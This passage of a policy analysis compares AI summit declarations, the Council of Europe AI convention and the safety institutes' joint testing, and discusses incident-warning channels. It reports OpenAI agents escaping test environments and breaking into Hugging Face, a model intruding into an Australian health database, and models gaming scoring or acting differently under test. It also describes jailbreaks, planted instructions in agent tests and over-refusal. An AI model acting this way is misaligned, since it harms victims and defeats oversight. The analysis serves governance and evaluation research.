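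The long first intervals for Paris and New Delhi mostly reflect the summit calendar. Each host was known about a year or more ahead. Diplomats tend to finish a text when the leaders arrive, so they probably did not need fifteen months to agree on the Paris statement.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call took seven weeks, less than any other text in the table. The latest official list of signatories, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, names nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). A day earlier, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states, ten companies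 and four civil society groups, and noted that others could still sign. The tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, is not on the Dutch list.

The official copies also differ in wording. In the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits verification, the most contentious of the four. Treaty practice prevents such discrepancies. The Council of Europe convention has a single signed original, with equally authentic English and French texts, and the Council's Secretary General sends certified copies to the states concerned.

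The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework covers loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" include test protocols and results. They do not settle who will run the repository, when it will open or who decides that a finding is sensitive. They only recognise the role the Network can play in making results comparable.

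**The second commitment**, on responsibility, contains both the firmest promises and the most qualified ones. All signatories promise strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", which has no effect in a country whose authorities have not established or recognised any. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already allows evaluation by an outsider of its choice could reasonably conclude that it need not change anything.

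The shutdown commitment has fewer loopholes. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use. A regulator could check whether such a mechanism exists, though the signatories do not say how quickly it must work or who may order its use. For models that anyone can download, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards, for example by abliteration, which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. Governments "recognize the need" for laws on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

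**The third commitment** is to share information and build early warning systems, though the signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. This promise is not qualified by "where appropriate", but it covers only concerns about systemic risks that the whistleblower has reasonable grounds for.

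The signatories set no deadlines for these commitments and agreed on no common risk limit, such as a dangerous ability that no released model may have. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is right about the text, which sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, was more favourable, writing that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, shared alerts and the responsibility of developers. But Stanciuc also reported that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

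A better defence of the Call is that its vagueness allowed it to be agreed quickly. To agree on a common limit, nine governments and several competing companies would have had to settle which abilities are too dangerous and how to measure them, which they could hardly have done in seven weeks. Some of them might then have refused to sign, and the Call would have lost its main advantage over the Call for Control, the participation of developers. The seven weeks are therefore a poor guide to how fast a club could agree on something demanding.

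The signatories also did not say which body would turn the commitments into practice. Britain plans to pursue common standards through the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, but it is another informal club.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the only binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. All its members negotiated the treaty, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part.

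The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* shows that most of the time spent negotiating the AI convention passed between meetings. The full committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, for a total of only 33 days, and its second meeting came more than five months after its first. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* dates a formal request from ministers to June 2022, a published draft to July 2023 and the final text to 15 March 2024. Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May but waited sixteen weeks for a suitable conference at which to open it for signature.

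The same 33 days would fit into seven months at five meeting days a month. That is probably too optimistic, because governments need time between meetings to consult ministries and settle their positions. But a text doesn't need two years of drafting just because it is binding.

Ratification has been the longer delay. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of three to four months. On 23 October 2026 it had one, from the EU, which does not count toward the three because it is not a member state. Even if the other four had arrived the next day, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027.

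The EU ratified twenty months after signing. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so opposition does little to explain the delay. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and participants at a conference in Zurich were still due to discuss its path to ratification in September 2026 (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026).

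Once the convention entered into force, its Conference of the Parties would come into existence, supported by the Council of Europe's existing staff. The conference would have a year to adopt its rules of procedure. Each party would have to report on its measures within two years of becoming a party. The earliest possible deadline for the first parties would be 1 February 2029, almost seven years after the first negotiating meeting.

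The convention would also do little about frontier models. Article 3 lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could disagree over whether the research exemption covers the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The Paris Call is clearer here because its promise on shutdown expressly includes training and internal use.

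The convention also contains vague wording, even though it is a treaty. Its parties must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate", the same phrase that weakens the Paris Call. Each state chooses how to deal with private companies and declares its choice. Norway will apply the convention's main obligations to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would meet its obligations towards companies through its AI Act, which it had passed in June 2024, before signing the convention. The convention therefore has little depth, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, for the EU, the only party that has ratified it.

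### How far AI moves in the meantime

Whether these delays matter depends on how fast the models change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

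METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR thought AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

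The convention's negotiators finished their text in March 2024, the month METR's earlier period begins. Anthropic's models then progressed for 19 months at the old pace and for 12 months at 1.9 times that pace, which is equivalent to about 23 months at the old pace. By October 2026, they had therefore made about as much progress as 42 months at the old pace would have brought. With the lowest and highest multipliers, the figure is 32 and 54 months, respectively. By the same measure, the seven weeks of the Paris Call correspond to about three months.

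A new treaty that took as long as the convention would need 58 months from the first meeting to entry into force. If the pace stayed at 1.9 times the old one, the models would make about nine years of progress at the old pace in that time. This calculation is rough because METR studied one company and mostly used tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. But even at the lowest estimate, the treaty would be more than five years behind.

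How quickly a treaty becomes obsolete depends on what is in it. A duty to assess risks before release still applies when a better model appears, but a list of dangerous abilities or a threshold based on computing power can be out of date within a year. The Council of Europe avoided the problem by regulating no particular technology, which is one reason its convention contains so little about frontier models. A treaty that did cover them would need a way for its parties to act early and to change its technical details later.

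### Making treaties faster

Negotiators have several devices for this. The first is provisional application, in which states apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar agreement on trade barriers, worked this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. States negotiating on frontier AI could agree to exchange test results or host a small secretariat from the day of signature. Provisional application works less well for duties that require new domestic law, because few governments could license or inspect AI companies under a treaty that their parliament had not yet approved. The Council of Europe convention has no clause on provisional application.

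Negotiators can also start with a general framework convention, which states may accept quickly, and leave the demanding rules for later protocols. The standard example of success is the protection of the ozone layer. States signed a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limited particular chemicals, in September 1987, and the protocol was in force by January 1989. This approach was slower for climate change, where the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 took more than seven years to enter into force because it needed ratification by states responsible for 55% of rich countries' emissions and the United States stayed out.

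An AI treaty on limits would face the same difficulty. The United States and China would each be reluctant to commit first, so the treaty would probably need a clause that brings it into force only after both ratify. Either government could then delay it indefinitely. The Council of Europe convention avoids this by requiring only five ratifications, but five small states could not limit frontier development. The convention's members could also use the framework model, since the convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

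Technical annexes make a treaty easier to update because states ratify the main duties once and let a vote or a committee change the details. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party six months after formal notice. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. These standards take effect unless a majority of member states object, though a state that cannot comply may opt out by giving notice.

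The mechanism should carry over to AI fairly well. A treaty could require testing above a threshold and leave the threshold itself, the tests and the reporting format to an annex. But governments may be less willing to accept the results. Ozone negotiators dealt with a list of chemicals that firms could measure by the tonne and eventually replace. An airline whose government ignores safety standards may lose access to foreign airports. An AI developer has no comparable substitute for a restricted capability, and its government might prefer to opt out of an inconvenient threshold. The Council of Europe convention is much less flexible than either model, because every party must accept any amendment.

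Political pressure may speed up a treaty more than anything else. The 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents entered into force six months after Chernobyl. It imposed only a limited duty when governments badly wanted one, and many could accept it almost at once. A similarly narrow AI treaty might move as quickly after a serious incident, but that is a poor reason to wait for one.

### What slows clubs down

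Clubs have no ratification stage, but they usually work by consensus, so any member can delay or weaken a decision. Diplomats often avoid the delay by adding a qualifier such as "where appropriate", which lets everyone sign on time but postpones the disagreement until somebody has to act. A club can therefore seem fast in the first interval but lose the time it saved when it reaches the third.

A change of government can also suddenly stop a club's work. The United States joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations under one president and refused the Paris statement under the next. Each host chose its own theme, and the summits' focus moved from safety in 2023 to action in 2025 and impact in 2026. The summits had no permanent staff who could insist that later meetings finish the work of earlier ones.

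A treaty offers only limited protection against this. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, so the present administration does not have to apply it. Even a state that has ratified can withdraw by giving notice, which takes effect three to four months later. Withdrawing is slower and more embarrassing than leaving a club, but much faster than bringing the convention into force.

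### Which interval depends on legal form

Legal form affects the second interval most clearly. The Network first met six months after the Seoul declaration, while the Council of Europe convention still had no working conference more than two years after it opened for signature. The direct cause of that delay is ratification, the only stage a club can skip entirely. The comparison includes only one treaty, which is about human rights, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that treaties take longer at this stage.

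The time needed to agree on a text depends less on its legal form than on how many states take part and how much they try to settle. More than fifty states negotiated the convention, while only nine signed the Paris Call, which left the hardest questions open. A few states could quickly draft a treaty with a single narrow duty, while an informal club could take years to agree on strict common limits.

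The evidence hardly favours either form on the third interval, the time to any effect on developers. Britain's institute tested models because Britain funded it and developers gave it access, and the EU regulates AI companies under a law passed before it signed the convention. In both cases the change in behaviour came from a government that had already decided to act. A planner who needs a working body within a year should therefore choose a club or a provisionally applied treaty, and should estimate the third interval from the members' existing national laws and budgets.

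## Agreeing how to test models: the network of AI safety institutes

The Network's institutes check advanced models for dangerous abilities and for weak spots in their safeguards. Britain's institute, for example, has tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for the ability to manipulate people, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

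A typical test is a set of a few hundred questions or tasks. Staff give the model these, score its responses and report the share it got right or handled safely. In the simple game described earlier, two institutes had to choose between method A and method B. A real test requires dozens of such choices, and someone who sees only the final score cannot tell what the institute chose.

### How one model gets different scores

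Some differences in test results come from how a model is hosted. Two companies may host the same model with different numerical precision or different limits on input length. Their versions can then differ materially in ability, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the Network published under its abbreviated name, NAAIMES. Even an institute that sets the model's randomness to zero may get different answers to the same question on two occasions, because the host processes requests in batches.

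The institute then decides how to put the questions to the model. It may include worked examples, tell the model to reason step by step, or give it tools such as a web browser. It may also switch off the safeguards, if it can, to test for knowledge that they would otherwise keep out of the answers. A question that works well in English may make little sense when translated literally.

Institutes must also choose how to score the replies. A simple program can check arithmetic, but nobody has one for checking whether a reply about money laundering is harmful, so institutes often use a second language model as the judge. The scores then depend on which model they choose and how they instruct it.

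The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success each time it tries a hacking task, and an institute gives it five independent tries at each task. The average success rate is 20%. If one success is enough to count a task as solved, the score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If most of the tries must succeed, the score is about 6%. All three figures correctly describe the same behaviour, but the 67% is more relevant to someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying, and the 6% to a company that wants to rely on the model.

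Finally, a model's own behavior can make a test unreliable. Models sometimes search for the answers online or exploit a loophole in the scoring, and they may behave differently when a question looks like part of a test. An institute has a fair chance of catching the first two by reading the transcripts. Measuring whether a model has recognized a test without mentioning it is still an open research problem.

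### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco six months after the Seoul summit, with the same ten members as today, according to ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024). The United States took the first chair. At the launch, NIST announced four priorities: safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. It also announced commitments of more than $11 million to fund research.

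In the first half of 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Members discussed a similar change for the Network when they met in Canada that July, but some opposed it, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. He added that members had agreed to keep working together on safety research even though their governments' approaches were diverging.

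The opposition lasted less than five months. The members adopted the present name and made Britain the coordinator in San Diego in December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

The first two governments to rename their institutes explained the Network's purpose differently. The UK government presented the Network's new name as a sign that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mostly about public trust and the benefits of adopting AI. The American explanation was more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that the agency's institute took part to further practices that "promote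 innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Critics had already accused Britain of giving up on safety. One of them, writing in Opinio Juris in November 2025, a few weeks before San Diego, argued that Britain had turned away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities, and cited both countries' refusal to sign the Paris summit statement. The new name fits that account.

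But the name probably changed more than the work did. The Network's first joint test, in 2024, was already about testing methods, and the institutes said then that they were not trying to produce new findings about safety. It is more concerning that the members left the interpretation of test results, one of the priorities at the launch, out of their 2026 guidance. They have also published no new Network-wide exercise since July 2025, five months before the renaming.

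### The joint exercises

The Network has published three exercises, the last of which had two separate strands. The table covers the multilingual part of the second.

| Exercise | Models | Institutes that ran them | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot**, October–November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages |
| **Multilingual safety**, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
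| **Fraud and data leaks by agents**, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one open-weight and one closed | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages |
| **Hacking by agents**, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | UK, EU, Australia | Two public sets of hacking tasks |

The pilot shows most clearly why the Network exists. In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Singapore still measured 89.9% accuracy, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. Correcting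 for these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

The reading test produced a larger disagreement, which debugging could not remove. On a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American team had asked the model to reason first and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. The teams agreed to document such choices and to report a range of results from different prompts. They also discussed registering their methods before future tests.

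The pilot had limits as a safety exercise. The institutes acknowledged that at least two of the three tests were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models, and anyone could download the model they used. These were sensible choices for a first collaboration, but the pilot could not show whether the institutes would share access to a dangerous unreleased model.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold up in other languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, using a third model as the judge, and people at the participating institutes checked its verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a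 warning but then helped anyway, and the judge accepted the warning. For example, when asked about DNA-testing a named person's hair, one model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained the requirements for the sample. The judge passed the reply, but the human annotator failed it.

Human annotators also had problems. The Canadian team, which assessed Cantonese, received a prompt meant to make the model violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so reproducing the poem would not have violated it there. Institutes may therefore judge the same response differently because their countries' laws differ.

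On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, the models stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results. Their protection was weakest against jailbreaks, prompts worded to bypass a model's rules. These figures come from one run per language and a small number of annotators. The institutes named the two models but did not reveal which got which score.

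**The third exercise** moved from chat to agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In response to the second exercise, the institutes used two judges instead of one, translated the instructions given to the models and judges, and asked annotators to record invented content and faulty reasoning as well as a pass or fail. In the fraud and data-leak strand, the agents faced three kinds of situation: a user who asked for something harmful, a harmless task with malicious instructions hidden in a file, and a harmless task that a careless agent could do unsafely, such as by posting a file that contained a password.

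UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that agents passed only about 60–70% of the tasks even in the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% for chat models in the earlier exercise. The two automated judges disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient.

The pass rate measures competence as well as safety. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists failures that include refusing a harmless task outright and being unable to use the tools, so the share of failures is not the share of dangerous actions. The sample was also small, with datasets totaling 158 tasks in each language. For a model that passes 40% of them, chance alone gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between languages that such a test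 might find.

The hacking strand deliberately varied the settings. Each agent began with ten attempts at every task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. The British institute warned that a more capable model might make better use of the higher limit, so evaluators should repeat this check rather than copy the 2.5-million-token limit. Raising the randomness setting made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other, which suggests that identical settings can be unfair to some models. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

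### Who did the work, and what changed

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published roles of all ten members. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Eight members have run a model at least once, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada doing so. Kenya translated, annotated and analysed Kiswahili responses. By the third exercise it was also writing tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments.

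Adan and colleagues argue that an institute in this position takes part in a test but has little authority over it. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Either way, an institute that has never run the test may be unable to repeat it when it doubts the result. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan institute would have had good reason to want to run the test itself.

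The joint results have changed how members test. The clearest example is that Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly evaluated how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them, because the third exercise had shown that agents struggle even then. No member appears to have publicly cited a joint result as its reason for restricting a model, changing a rule or refusing a purchase. That is not very surprising, since the exercises used small samples and the findings were described as indicative. The benefit so far is therefore better measurement, and any effect on the safety of frontier models is indirect.

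### What members agree on

After San Diego the members published eight areas of consensus. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that an evaluator should:

- set a clear objective before the test
- report methods openly enough for others to repeat it
- match the settings to the purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its ordinary use
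- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

A competent institute would be unlikely to object to any of these. The July 2026 guidance is more useful because its instructions are specific enough that compliance can be checked. Evaluators should not tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, which the Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, they should explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the set and keep the rest unseen until the end. They should also check an automated judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, keep full logs, and record the model version, the host,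 the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

The recommended split makes scores on small tests less precise. An institute that applied it to 158 tasks would have about 40 left for the final score, and the margin of error at a 40% pass rate would grow from about 8 percentage points to 15. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

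The guidance settles half of the dispute over the reading test. Evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way, but may vary the prompts if they want to find the most that each model can do. Three institutes could follow this advice and still report 73, 78 and 83, though they would at least have to record why.

The American institute seems to have done well in the negotiation over methods. The guidance builds on, and repeatedly refers evaluators to, NIST AI 800-2, a set of draft practices for automated tests that the American agency had already written. In the earlier game, an institute gets 5 rather than 3 when everyone adopts its favourite method. Publishing a detailed draft first is an easy way to get others to adopt it, and they still gain from having a common method.

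The guidance's omissions matter more for frontier safety. It covers only existing automated tests. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do before. Most of the worrying questions about frontier models fall into these categories. The members defend this scope by saying that new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and the guidance points to other work on agents. According to AISI, they have promised to give agents particular attention next.

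They also disagree or are undecided on larger questions, including whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, how much detail to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. Members have started to publish separate papers on these questions. The French institute, for example, advises evaluators with little money to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, and the Network could usefully do the same in its next exercise.

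### Access depends on national agreements

The Network cannot require companies to provide their models, or members to follow the guidance or share their findings. For access to models, it depends on what each member can obtain in its own jurisdiction. Even the companies that signed the Paris Call recognised only the Network's role in making results comparable.

The American institute has the widest known access to models, through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards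 and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. By then the institute had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and Tom's Hardware noted that every major American frontier developer now took part voluntarily.

This is far more than the Network has obtained for its joint tests, which mostly used models that anyone could download. But it is now doubtful whether the American institute can share what it learns. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

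In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Network therefore has a member that can test the leading models before release but may tell the other nine members very little about those models.

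Britain's institute also tests models by agreement with developers. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses. But the Commission holds that power under EU law and cannot use it on behalf of countries outside the EU, such as Kenya or Japan.

Voluntary access affects what an institute can publish as well as what it can test. Even if an agreement lets the institute publish freely, the institute has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company, because it will need the company's consent to test the next model. Outside evaluators have the same problem. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter written after several company heads called for evaluators to work inside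 their firms. The signatories welcomed the idea but wanted the evaluators to have full editorial control and to take no payment that depended on their findings.

China's absence matters less for testing than it would for limits on development. Members can download Chinese open-weight models and test them without permission. But they cannot test the models Chinese companies keep private, and Chinese evaluators have no part in choosing the methods. Since the American institute says it takes part to counter authoritarian influence, an invitation to China seems unlikely.

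### What treaty inspectors would add

A treaty could give inspectors the right to test a model without its developer's consent. It could also give them a permanent budget and make them answerable to all the parties, which would protect them from the kind of pressure the Associated Press described. The parties could require inspectors to report certain results to every member. China might join such a body, but it would have to accept the same access to its own developers.

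The main risk is that companies would share less. A developer already takes a considerable risk when it gives its own government an unreleased model with the safeguards removed. It would have more to fear from an international team, since a leak could help a competitor or a hostile state, and its government would probably share that fear. Companies might also respond to a legal duty by supplying only what the treaty required and referring informal questions to their lawyers. METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier, is an example of how much a willing company may show an outsider.

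How companies would behave is uncertain, because no international body has had such a right over AI models. The Commission's use of its own power should provide some early evidence. If developers keep giving European evaluators unreleased models and staff time after the first compulsory request, the fear of losing their cooperation will look exaggerated.

Legal powers would not resolve disagreements about measurement. Suppose a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on the pilot's reading test. Only the American result would have triggered the duty, and a government accused of a breach could have cited the lower British and Singaporean results in its defence. Inspectors would need agreed prompts, scoring rules and margins of error before they could use such a threshold, and the Network's institutes are already working on these without a treaty.

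## Sharing warnings about incidents and dangerous capabilities

An institute that tests a model by an agreed method may discover something that others urgently need to know. But the method gives the institute no incentive to warn them, and a warning can considerably harm the sender's interests.

To warn others that its agents have escaped from a test, a developer has to admit that it lost control of them. A warning detailed enough to be useful may also reveal the company's training methods to competitors or an unpatched security hole to attackers. Lawyers for anyone the agents harmed could use it as evidence. Governments have similar reasons to keep quiet, especially about failures at a national champion or in their own secret programmes.

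*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparation for AI failures as a public good. Many people benefit from it, but the costs fall on the few who must slow down or pay for standby capacity, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to act.

Suppose a developer loses 3 by reporting an incident, and 10 if it hides the incident and someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is q, hiding the incident loses the developer 10q on average, so reporting is the better choice only when q is above 0.3. This calculation leaves out the harm that a warning would spare everyone else, however large. Legal protection that cut the loss from reporting to 1 would lower the threshold to 0.1, and so would a penalty that raised the loss from discovered concealment to 30. But the penalty could also discourage companies from investigating strange log entries,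 since a company that never investigates has nothing to conceal.

### What a channel has to settle

Whoever sets up a warning channel must decide what triggers a report, who receives it, how fast it must arrive, how much detail it contains, what protection the sender gets and what the receiver must do next.

Deciding what should trigger a report is probably the hardest of these. A rule limited to deaths and injuries is clear but would leave out most near misses, which offer lessons before anyone is hurt. A broad rule would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 odd events occur in a company's tests each month, and five are serious. A rule that catches four of the five but also flags 5% of the harmless events produces about 54 reports, 50 of them false alarms, and recipients will soon stop reading them carefully. Dangerous capabilities are harder still because there may be only a test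 result, with no event to report, and three competent institutes can get three different results from the same test.

Who should receive a warning depends on its purpose. A potential victim needs to know what to look for in its own systems, other developers need to know which safeguard failed, and a government needs to know whether to intervene.

Fast warnings matter most to the victims. A 2025 California law gave frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for five days in July 2026, so a report on day 15 would have helped investigators but come too late for the defenders. Early reports cannot be very detailed, since nobody understands an incident well in its first hours. A sensible compromise is to send a short notice at once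 and a technical account later.

Aviation has a well-tested way to protect people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. AI developers could be offered a similar waiver, but removing their names would mostly fail to keep them anonymous. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, and a useful description of a failed model would often identify its maker.

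Designers of warning systems often neglect what recipients must do once they receive a warning. Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. A public authority would look for gaps between the plans, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. The bonds would need a regulator with real powers, but an informal club could start with the plans. Mengesha warns that without such plans, the people handling a crisis may be discussing it with one another for the first time.

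### Who learned what in the summer of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's models are a good test of these choices. In the earlier one, in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed.

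In July a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environments, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face was in a fairly good position for a victim because it could investigate what the agents had done on its own systems. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the UN's scientific panel published a detailed account as the General Assembly opened in September. On 23 September Australia's prime minister told the public about the health database.

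The Australian public therefore learned of the June incident 12 to 16 weeks after it happened. The government must have known by the time of the press conference, but it may have found out earlier.

When OpenAI found out matters even more. If its staff noticed the Australian intrusion in June, a prompt warning would have given other organisations several weeks to prepare before the break-in at Hugging Face. If they discovered it only later, while reviewing old records, no channel, however well designed, could have carried the warning in time, because a company can't warn others about a problem it hasn't noticed.

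### The companies' own channel

The Frontier Model Forum is the channel OpenAI could have used most easily. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI.

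This scope is sensible because it includes capabilities as well as incidents, so a member could warn the others about an ability it had found in an unreleased model. Unlike most foreign ministries, the members also have the technical knowledge to act on such a warning the same day.

The Forum keeps the exchanges confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the agreement works. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. This shows competitors can share sensitive information quickly when they have a common opponent. It is weaker evidence that a member would report its own failure, because a company has little reason to be ashamed that someone tried to copy its model.

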